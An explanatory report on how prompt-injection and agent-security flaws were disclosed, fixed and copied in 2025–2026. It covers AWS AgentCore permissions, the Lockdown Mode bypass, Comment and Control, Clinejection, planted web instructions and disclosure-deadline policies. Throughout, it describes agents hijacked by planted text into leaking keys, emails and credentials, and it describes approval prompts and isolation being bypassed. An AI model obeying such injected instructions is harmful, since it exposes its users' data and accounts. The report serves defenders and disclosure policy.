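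The other weakness was that AgentCore's default permissions covered all the agents in a region instead of only the one using them. Zenity reported this on 12 January 2026. In late February AWS said it was working on the underlying cause. Zenity found the permissions unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September. By then an agent could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch their stored passwords.

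AWS therefore took between 161 and 260 days to narrow the permissions. Under a 90-day deadline like Project Zero's, Zenity could have published on 12 April, when the permissions were still broad. AWS closed Zenity's report about the credentials as "informative" that same day.

AWS made the change before Zenity's October publication, so the publication cannot have caused it, although AWS may have expected the publication. The private report probably contributed, but on its own it had produced no visible change in more than five months. Meanwhile, Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, had publicly described a similar problem. It found that AWS's starter kit for AgentCore gave new agents permissions across the whole account, so one compromised agent could take over all the others. Unit 42 thought the default settings prioritized easy deployment over restricting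 access.

AWS narrowed the permissions after Unit 42's publication, so public criticism may have helped. The delay could also have had an ordinary engineering reason, since some customers' agents may have relied on the broad permissions and could have stopped working if AWS had removed them suddenly. AWS's statements do not show whether the criticism helped, because the company denied that there was a vulnerability and described what Zenity had found as "expected and documented behavior".

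AWS was more open about the effect of another report on AgentCore. The researcher Kinnaird McQuade had found that data could leak from the isolated environment in which agents run code. According to Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter*, AWS said that the report had "prompted us to update our documentation". This is unusually direct evidence that a report led to a change, but the change AWS described was to the documentation rather than the product, so customers still had to read the new text and act on it.

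The narrower permissions are the clearest design change in the table. An attacker may still find words that make an agent misbehave, but the damage should mostly be limited to that agent. Google's platform reportedly had the same weakness as Amazon's. In *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July that one compromised agent there could take over every other agent in the same project.

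### Similar flaws that came back

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could extract a user's chat history and stored memories from ChatGPT. OpenAI later offered Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts ChatGPT to make such theft harder. In November 2026 researchers extracted chats from ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode and without any action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI patched the fault, which was in the feature that previews web pages inside a chat.

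Lockdown Mode was a broader defence than a block on one prompt, and the researchers got around it through an ordinary bug in one feature. Their attack produced the same result as before, but that does not mean OpenAI's earlier repairs had failed. OpenAI could fix the bug without teaching the model to recognise every malicious instruction. Restrictions of this kind can turn part of the prompt injection problem into software flaws that a vendor knows how to fix, though each new feature may introduce another.

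Either the private report or the approaching publication could have prompted the November patch, and the available dates are not enough to tell which did. It is also uncertain whether Rehberger's demonstration led to Lockdown Mode, because many researchers had shown similar thefts by the time OpenAI introduced it.

In August 2025, the security company SafeBreach helped show that attackers could plant instructions for Google's Gemini in calendar invitations. In January 2026, researchers at Miggo Security again used calendar invitations to make Gemini act against its users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Days later, an attack called Reprompt showed that injected instructions could take over a user's Microsoft Copilot session, seven months after EchoLeak was published.

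A public demonstration on one company's product does not reliably lead its competitors to protect theirs. In March 2026 Zenity disclosed PleaseFix, a group of weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet and other browsers with built-in agents. An attacker could use them to read files on the user's computer or steal passwords. At Black Hat in August, Zenity said that the same kind of attack had worked on every major agent browser it tested. The industry had apparently not fixed the weakness in the five months after the disclosure, though Zenity may have run some of the tests before March.

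Zenity's cofounder, Michael Bargury, described PleaseFix as "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" rather than a bug. But his company reported the AgentCore weaknesses privately and published them only after AWS had made changes. This fits his earlier view that private disclosure makes sense for mistakes in an agent's design but not for every successful prompt.

### A month of daily disclosures

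Rehberger's ChatGPT post opened a series called the Month of AI Bugs. He published almost every day in August 2025, mostly about coding agents. The *Wrap Up* on his site, Embrace the Red, lists 29 posts. They cover products from large companies, such as Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and GitHub Copilot, and from smaller ones, such as Windsurf and Devin.

Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws in Rehberger's series after private reports. Rehberger also intended the series to put pressure on vendors that had not responded by drawing attention to them, to "encourage accountability and timely action".

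The flaws that vendors had already fixed are evidence that private notice works. The effect of publicity would show in whether the unresponsive vendors acted after Rehberger named them. His closing list does not show this because it gives no dates for reports or fixes. Two of the three posts on Amp, a coding agent, mention the vendor's fix in their titles. Most of the other titles describe only the weakness, though some of those vendors had also fixed their flaws by then.

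The series showed how widely vendors had repeated one another's mistakes. Four posts, on Jules, Amp, Amazon Q and Windsurf, concern instructions that people cannot see but the model can read. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "a fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how common such weaknesses remained almost three years after people began discussing them. A report on one product could not have shown this as well. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper from Embrace the Red, later described patterns that recurred across more than two dozen of the flaws, and may help developers more than the individual posts did.

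There is little sign that the series removed the weakness from coding agents. A January 2026 review of 78 studies, cited by The Next Web, found that every tested coding agent was vulnerable to prompt injection and that attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. But many of those studies probably tested products from before August, so the review cannot measure what vendors changed afterwards.

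### Bounties without public warnings

Vendors can fix a privately reported flaw without telling users about it. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, described an attack he called Comment and Control. It worked on three agents that help programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The agents read text that outsiders can post there, and Guan planted instructions in that text that made the agents reveal secret keys and access tokens. An attacker could use these to act as the project's owner or run up charges on the owner's AI account.

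The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw privately. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none had requested a CVE entry or issued a public advisory at the time of publication.

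Guan reported the flaw in Anthropic's agent in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal sensitive credentials, and he showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It also added a warning to the agent's documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only contributions from trusted people.

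GitHub first replied that this was a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub said the work had "sparked some great internal discussions" but classed the problem as a known limitation of the product's architecture. Google paid $1,337. None of the companies answered Lyons's questions about why they had not warned users.

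The repairs were narrow. Google added instructions telling Gemini to be more careful, but the agent kept all the tools an attacker could misuse. Anthropic removed one tool that Guan's attack had used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different wording, although he had not tried to fully defeat the new version. He wanted Anthropic to change the design so that the agent had only the tools it needs for reviewing code.

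Guan's private reports led to these repairs, since Anthropic and GitHub both responded before he published. The public warning came only with his publication. He said he knew that some users had set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable". CERT/CC's objection to silent fixes applies here. Anthropic's documentation note could help new users, but few existing users are likely to reread the instructions for a tool that seems to work.

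These companies had issued CVE identifiers for other flaws in their agents. Rehberger's list includes one for Claude Code and another for GitHub Copilot, both from 2025, and Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak, which was also a prompt injection. The decision therefore did not follow a simple rule excluding prompt injections. It also did not match users' needs, since EchoLeak got an identifier although Microsoft had fixed it for everyone, while the flaws in the Anthropic and Google tools got none although people running old versions had to update them themselves.

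### Permission prompts, isolation and published attack rates

Most changes that can be traced to a particular demonstration are small, such as a blocked tool or a paragraph in the documentation. Vendors have also introduced broader protections, but these are harder to attribute. Several existed before the demonstrations described here, and the researchers had to defeat them.

Many agents now ask for permission before they act. The July 2026 attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, shows the value and limits of this. Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in the browser could make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Constantin explains that Claude for Chrome waited for the user to click before it began certain tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had let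 Claude act without asking, because they would see nothing happen.

Attackers can sometimes turn off approval prompts or hide what a person is approving. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents that OpenAI fixed before Zenity disclosed it in July. If an employee clicked a malicious link, a new agent started running inside the company with that employee's access and with approvals switched off. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a person had to assign the task to the agent but could not see the harmful instructions they were approving.

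Isolation has similar limits. AWS ran each AgentCore agent in its own small virtual machine, which should have kept a compromised agent away from the others. But the credentials inside the machine also worked outside it, so an attacker could bypass the separation without breaking it. GitHub protected Copilot with a network firewall, a filter for sensitive settings and a scanner for leaked secrets, and Guan got past all three. These demonstrations showed the vendors specifically where the barriers failed, which a general warning about prompt injection would not have done.

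Vendors also publish how often attacks on their models succeed. Anthropic does so in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The reported success rates fell quickly during 2026.

Public demonstrations may have encouraged companies to publish these rates by prompting customers to ask about the danger. But the improvement probably came more from systematic testing, such as public competitions and OpenAI's GPT-Red, which gives developers thousands of attacks to train against rather than the single attack in a demonstration.

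A low attack rate also measures only part of an agent's security. In Claude for Chrome, the software around the model treated an attacker's forged clicks as the user's own, so even a model that could not be persuaded to disobey its user would have read the email. AgentCore's broad permissions and the preview bug in ChatGPT also lay outside the model, and researchers found them by examining complete products.

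## What attackers have taken from published agent exploits

Vendors had often blocked an exploit before the researcher's demonstration of it became public, so copying it exactly would have failed against an updated product. Attackers could still try the same idea elsewhere or target users who had not updated. The clearest case of copying is an attack on the coding agent Cline in early 2026, which began before the researcher's article came out. For most other known attacks on agents, nobody has shown where the attackers got their method.

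### A test for copying

Three things together suggest that an attacker used a published exploit: the attack came after outsiders could see the exploit, it shares distinctive features with the exploit, and nobody had seen such attacks before. The shared features must be ones that two people would be unlikely to invent separately, such as an odd file name or an identical sentence, and not just the same general kind of weakness.

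The table grades the main cases. "Copied" means that the attack and a published exploit share features too specific to be a coincidence. "Probably copied" means that the evidence suggests the attackers used a researcher's work, but one link in that evidence is missing. "Independent" means that the attackers developed their own exploit. "Unknown" means that nobody has published a comparison between the attack and earlier exploits.

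| Attack | Date | What was already public | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages that misused coding agents (Nx) | August 2025 | Many demonstrations against coding agents | Unknown |
| Web page written to fool AI advertising reviewers | December 2025 | Most of the general techniques | Unknown |
| Planted bug report at Cline | 28 January 2026 | The researcher's test, but not the article | Copied |
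| Unauthorised release of Cline | 17 February 2026 | The test and the article | Probably copied |
| Attacks on Langflow | 18 March 2026 | A detailed advisory, but no known exploit code | Independent |
| Attacks on Flowise | April 2026 | A packaged exploit, for over four months | Unknown |
| Theft from Binance | October 2026 | No relevant exploit identified | Unknown |

### Cline: copied before the disclosure

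Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to answer bug reports, which anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions planted in a bug report could make this second agent run an outsider's code. An attacker could then steal the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline.

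In *Clinejection*, Khan describes reporting the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. Khan followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, 39 days after the first report. In its *Postmortem* (2026), Cline confirmed that it had not dealt with the report until then. It removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of the disclosure.

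Cline also started replacing its publishing credentials that day, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry from which developers download Cline's command-line version. The exposed credential still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

That version stayed up for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026). Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages and some people download them more than once. The only change in the unauthorised version was that it also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, judged the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

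The damage could have been much greater, because the flaw also exposed the credentials for publishing Cline's code editor extensions. These had more than five million installations, many of which update automatically. Cline found no unauthorised releases of the extensions.

Whoever stole the credential through Cline's flaw almost certainly did so before Khan's article disclosed the flaw, because Cline removed it half an hour after the article appeared. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the attack as following the disclosure by eight days, which makes it look as though the attacker learned what to do from Khan's article.

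*Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, a forensic note in Michael Bargury's newsletter, traces the break-in to a bug report posted on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. The planted instruction in that report matched Khan's proof of concept. It even contained an invented software name that also appears in Khan's test log. The note concludes that the attacker had found the proof of concept in public view and used it before Khan announced anything. (The note dates the article to 7 February instead of 9 February, but the order is the same.)

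Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February. The failures showed signs of a tool that Khan had written and released for an earlier project, so the attacker may have used two pieces of Khan's work. When Khan wrote the article, it was unclear whether another researcher or a criminal had caused them. Khan later told the newsletter which accounts in the investigation were Khan's own. This was necessary because a researcher's tests and a real attack can leave similar traces.

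The bug report of 28 January meets all three parts of the test. It is slightly less certain that the unauthorised release does, because nobody has identified the person who published it or proved that the same person posted the bug report. On 10 February, a week before the release, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan presumes that the publisher had exploited the same flaw, which is the simplest explanation.

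The copied wording shows that this attacker used Khan's work, and the proof of concept must have saved some effort. An attacker might have managed without it, since another security company, Aikido, had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration, and anyone could read Cline's settings.

The article probably reduced the harm, because it led Cline to close the flaw and replace the credentials for its editor extensions. Those credentials would otherwise have stayed exposed while Cline left the private report unanswered. Khan also passed on the anonymous email and warned Cline that it might have missed some credentials. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced them all, but admitted after the attack that Khan had been right.

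Publication could also have done harm. If the thief learned from the article that the credentials would soon stop working, that may have prompted them to use the last one while it still worked. There is no direct evidence of this, and a thief with more time and all the credentials could have done more damage.

### Langflow and Flowise: speed without public code

Langflow and Flowise are open-source programs for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Both had ordinary software bugs that let an attacker run code on the server. Breaking into such a server can be especially valuable to an attacker because it often holds keys to AI services, databases and cloud accounts.

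Langflow's developers published an advisory about one such flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on the evening of 17 March 2026. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, reports that the first attack on the company's decoy servers came 20 hours later. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable part of the program and explained how the flaw worked, which was enough for attackers to write their own exploit.

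The first wave of attackers used automated scans to find vulnerable servers. Their traffic contained the flaw's new CVE number, so they had clearly read about the disclosure. They used a common scanning tool whose official collection had no check for this flaw, so Sysdig concluded that someone had probably written one privately. About 25 hours after the advisory, a more skilled attacker was collecting passwords and keys from the decoys.

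In this case, the attackers seem to have written the exploit themselves, relying only on the warning to owners. Keeping a proof of concept secret gave those owners less than a day of extra time.

Sysdig's evidence has some gaps. The company set up its decoys only after the advisory, so it could not have seen earlier attacks. Its search for public exploit code centred on GitHub, so it could have missed code shared elsewhere. The attacks came from six internet addresses in 48 hours, and Sysdig thought four probably belonged to one operator and two to another. This shows how fast attackers can work, but not whether many worked that fast or how many real servers they entered.

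The public record of a Flowise flaw with the highest possible severity score dates from 22 September 2025, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), and Flowise released a patch that month. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 11/28/2025* (2025) announced an exploit for it in Metasploit, a toolkit used by security testers, and from then on an attacker needed very little skill to exploit the flaw. Valentin Lobstein, who helped write the Metasploit exploit, released code for the n8n flaw six weeks later.

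Yet the security company VulnCheck did not detect an attack until April 2026, more than four months after the packaged exploit came out. The early activity came from a single IP address, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that nobody knew how many still ran a vulnerable version.

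The attack came after publication, and VulnCheck had seen no earlier ones. Without a comparison of the attacker's code and the Metasploit version, it is unclear whether the attacker used that version, changed it or wrote something new.

Attackers may have exploited the Langflow flaw faster than the Flowise one because anyone could attack an exposed Langflow server without logging in. According to Flowise's advisory, an attacker needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, although Rapid7's description implies that some servers required no login. Attackers may also have preferred other ways into Flowise, since they had already exploited two of its other flaws. Or they may have used this flaw earlier against servers that VulnCheck was not watching.

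These two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Langflow fits the wider finding that many attacks begin before a public exploit exists. In the Flowise case, an easy exploit was public for months before anyone reported an attack.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Several groups searched the web for indirect prompt injections in 2026. They found thousands of planted instructions but few serious attacks.

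*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) contains the most detailed count of planted instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, because many pages only discuss the subject, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387.

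Website operators had placed 78% of these on their own sites, usually out of sight of human visitors, and most were not attacks on the agent's user. The most common aim was to make a visiting program produce useless output, such as random numbers. Others were notices to AI companies not to reuse the content, or tests of whether a visitor was a machine. About a tenth were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a business or a job applicant. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to steal data.

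Google searched the same archive and described its results in April 2026. It found pranks, requests to add helpful context to summaries, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few instructions were aimed at stealing data, and some told an agent to delete the user's files. Google thought even these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners and unlikely to work.

The number of instructions that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be thousands or a few dozen. The figure covers only three months and includes pranks that ask for something destructive. Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents gained abilities.

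In a March 2026 article based on its own monitoring data, Unit 42 wrote that attackers were now actively using the technique. It described 12 cases, including pages designed to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a stranger. About 14% of the instructions it had detected were meant to destroy data, while the largest group, about 29%, were meant only to produce irrelevant output.

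| Study | Where it looked | Number found | Serious attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two targeted searches | 15,387 | 13 aimed at data theft and 157 at running commands |
| Google | An archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month | No total published | A small number aimed at data theft |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | No total published, 12 cases described | 14.2% aimed at destroying data |

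The shares differ partly because a security company's monitoring is likely to pick up dangerous sites more often than a general web archive does. In the archive study, attempts to run commands were only about 1% of the total. Unit 42 also graded instructions by their intended effect, not by whether they could succeed. One of its "critical" examples came from someone apparently trying to sabotage programs that copied their website.

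None of these studies identified a victim. Unit 42's most elaborate example was a fraudulent advertisement from December 2025 containing 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed reviewing system.

Tests suggest that most planted instructions would fail. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary of each. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, a format that removes clues that the instruction was hidden. The low rate for some other formats is misleading because the pages were too long for certain models, which failed to produce a usable summary. The models also had no tools, so the tests don't show what a complete agent would have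 done.

### Whether the planted text came from researchers

The planted instructions are very repetitive. In the archive study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and nearly all told the model to drop its current task and do something else. People were obviously copying from somewhere, but this wording circulates widely, with no clear source, so its use does not show that anyone copied a particular demonstration.

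The dates of the planted instructions support this. The researchers checked the Internet Archive, which had copies from a year earlier for 89% of the pages. About two-thirds of those copies already contained planted instructions. Those instructions were therefore in place by around October 2024, so they can't have come from EchoLeak, the Month of AI Bugs or the other demonstrations of 2025.

The share rises to 77% six months before the crawl and 93% three months before, but these figures don't measure a growth rate. The study included only pages that had instructions in October 2025, which left out pages whose owners had removed the instructions by then. The earlier shares would look lower even if the total number of pages with instructions had not changed.

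Google's search is more direct evidence of whether attackers copy published exploits. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research on a large scale. If many attackers had pasted published prompts into web pages, a search for known patterns should have found at least some of them.

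This evidence is limited because it comes from an archive of public web pages, and many of the 2025 exploits did not involve web pages. EchoLeak, for example, arrived by email, and one attack on Gemini came through calendar invitations. The archive also leaves out most social media, and it can miss malicious sites that show their instructions only to AI agents and a normal page to everyone else.

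The search method also affects how crude the attacks appear. Both archive studies began by searching for familiar phrases, so they could easily have missed an attacker who reworded a researcher's idea or expressed it in a language other than English. The security company Forcepoint, which published its findings in the same week as Google, also flagged pages by stock phrases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

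The fraudulent advertisement is the web case most likely to include techniques taken from published exploits. Its author combined many ways of hiding and disguising an instruction and labelled each one in the page's code. Security researchers had already described most of these methods. The author may have collected them from the researchers' articles or asked a language model for a list. Unit 42 did not trace the text to any earlier publication, so the source is unknown.

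### Other attacks through AI tools

In August 2025 attackers added malicious code to packages for Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. According to Snyk, the code started any coding agent it found on the developer's computer, with the agent's safety prompts switched off, and used it to look for secrets to steal. The agents included Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q.

The attack happened in the same month as Johann Rehberger's daily series on flaws in coding agents, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. The attackers were already running their own code on the computer and used settings the agents offered, so they did not need a prompt injection exploit to get in.

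Other attackers use their own AI. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes intrusions in which AI did the hands-on work, including espionage linked to China and a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. These cases don't show that attackers have copied exploits against other people's agents, so counting them as attacks on agents would exaggerate how much criminals have taken from published demonstrations.

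In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft so far to involve a victim's own AI tool. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

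The tool was one of Binance's own. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who thought that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. No published exploit is known to have played a part.

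## Rules for when and how much to publish

Disclosure rules set when a flaw becomes public and how much detail is released. The date puts pressure on the vendor, and withholding details limits what attackers gain. Most of these rules come from organisations that dealt with software people install on their own machines. Both the dates and the limits on detail are harder to apply to AI agents.

### Deadlines from 90 days to 30

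CERT/CC announced in October 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has the same 45-day period. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system.

CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already a hard deadline for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one would not realistically help. It publishes flaws that have no patch partly because, in its experience, people who see no responsible way to get a flaw published often release it themselves to make the vendor act.

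Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, users have 30 days to install the patch before the details are published, so a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77. Vendors can get a 14-day extension, but it does not delay publication beyond day 120, so a patch on day 104 leaves users only 16 days to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to patch it.

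Google Project Zero lists ten exceptions to its disclosure deadline in 2,103 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. The team argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws barely helps attackers, because an attack usually combines several exploits, and anyone able to build the others could manage without the published flaw. This argument is reasonable for phones and browsers, which attackers often have to break in several steps, but much weaker for prompt injection, where a single email can be the whole attack.

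In November 2026 Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines, contrary to CERT/CC's advice. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not flaws that outsiders find in Claude. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes and that they make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. It says it is already seeing more of this rediscovery but gives no figures.

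Many vendors would have to work much faster under a shorter deadline. Google Project Zero was still setting 90-day deadlines at the end of October 2026. By early November, vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports, 19 of them within 30 days and 29 within 45. A shorter deadline would have given those vendors more reason to hurry, but the count also leaves out reports that were still open.

Anthropic promises to send a patch or other remedy with its reports where possible, and to allow more time for critical infrastructure and changes to standards. When some serious flaws remained unpublished after its existing 90-day deadline, it gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline puts little pressure on vendors that don't expect the finder to enforce it.

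OpenAI does not commit to publication dates for flaws it finds in other companies' products. It may publish if the vendor doesn't respond or act, or if there is credible evidence of attacks. This lets OpenAI adjust to each case, but a vendor has no date to plan around.

### Notice first, code later

About a week after each report, Project Zero publishes an early notice with the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It is mainly for companies that build another vendor's code into their own products and need to prepare for a fix.

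Many agents run only on their vendor's servers, with no other company between vendor and user. Willis accepts that the notice may bring these vendors only unwelcome attention. Users would not learn from it which permission to remove or which content to keep away from the agent, and attackers would learn little because they already know that agents can follow planted instructions.

The rules differ more over exploit code. When CERT/CC introduced its deadline in 2000, Government Technology reported that the group would continue to withhold exploits. Project Zero usually publishes a proof of concept along with the other details. It argues that defenders can use the code to test a fix or recognise an attack, that the code usually needs a lot more work before anyone could use it in an attack, and that attackers study patches anyway. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a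 patch instead of 45.

Closed contests make the results public but not the methods. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, researchers break into products in front of judges. The public learns which attempts succeeded, while the vendors receive the methods and time to repair the flaws. The organisers of the 2026 prompt injection competition likewise published success rates but kept most of the attacks private. OpenAI (2026) also runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms. If the vendor alone decides whether to announce the results of such a campaign, the campaign leads to fixes but puts no public pressure on the vendor.

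### Where agents don't fit

Customers of a hosted agent don't need the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a fix, because the vendor can update the agent for all of them at once. The delay could still protect users of other agents with the same weakness. Hosting also makes a fix hard to confirm from outside, because the vendor can change the model or its filters at any time without an announcement. A researcher whose attack stops working may not know whether the vendor fixed the weakness.

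Deadlines also require a way to tell when a flaw has been fixed, and there is no agreed test of that for prompt injection. OpenAI does have a test for which reports to accept. Since March 2026, its safety bounty has covered text that hijacks a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time.

An attack that works 40% of the time would fall short of the 50% threshold, although an attacker who tried it twice would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. It is also hard to measure whether an attack meets the threshold. If its true success rate is exactly 50%, a researcher who tries it ten times has about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. If a vendor reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack would no longer qualify, but it would still be dangerous.

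Flaws that many products share also complicate disclosure. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Five that Alt Security had identified publicly had fixes, while many it had reported privately were still waiting for them. Vendors can repair flaws like these one product at a time. If the weakness were in the protocol itself, the first vendor's patch could reveal it to people attacking other vendors' products.

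CERT/CC shares reports in advance with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products are not affected. Project Zero normally refuses requests to share reports early because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. For an injection that works on many agents, CERT/CC's approach would warn more of the vendors who need to know, but each extra recipient could leak a working attack.

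Vendors may reject a report because they regard the behaviour as expected. Project Zero then publishes the technical details immediately, with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team reasons that if the vendor doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, there is no vulnerability to keep secret. It says this policy has led vendors to assess its reports more carefully.

Applying this policy to an agent would discourage vendors from dismissing injections as known limitations. It could also make public a working attack that nobody intends to block.

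If a vendor declines to assign a CVE identifier to a vulnerability, CERT/CC can assign one in cases it coordinates, which creates the missing public record. That could have helped users of the GitHub agents whose makers paid bounties without issuing advisories, although CERT/CC does not take every case.

### The AI companies' own terms

Researchers who report a flaw to an AI company usually accept the company's terms on what counts as a flaw and when they may talk about it. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE identifiers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and other unwanted model behaviour. An injection against a hosted agent can therefore earn a reward under the safety bounty without receiving a CVE identifier.

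OpenAI asks researchers not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and says it will then agree on a timeline with them. Its CVE policy sets no limit on how long the fix may take. OpenAI's first bug bounty had more definite terms. Findings were confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, which manages such programmes. In a version of the terms published there, Anthropic says it is working on a broader fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code. Until that is done, it will probably close new bypass reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Fixing the whole class at once makes sense, but a researcher who finds a new method may get no separate acknowledgement that it works.

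Under the same terms, Anthropic treats some risks as the user's responsibility. One such risk arises when people let Claude Code accept its own edits. It can then change any file in its working folder, and other programs may run those files. A demonstration of this would therefore probably not count as a flaw, however much damage it did.

Google opened a separate bug bounty for AI products in October 2025. It covered attacks that make a product take unauthorised actions or leak private data, but not prompts that only make a model produce forbidden content. Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, which is why EchoLeak received a public CVE entry. A similar flaw on OpenAI's servers probably would not receive one under OpenAI's general rule.

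### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a researcher has followed such terms. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report, reviewed by the Washington Post, from Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral said its AI agents had needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. The agents were the attackers' tools, and the flaws were in ordinary business software from other companies.

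Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which means the whole effort took longer than the 12 hours.

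*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, gives more of Anthropic's side. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It kept the affected software off until the supplier confirmed a fix, so the publicity did not expose Anthropic to the same attack again.

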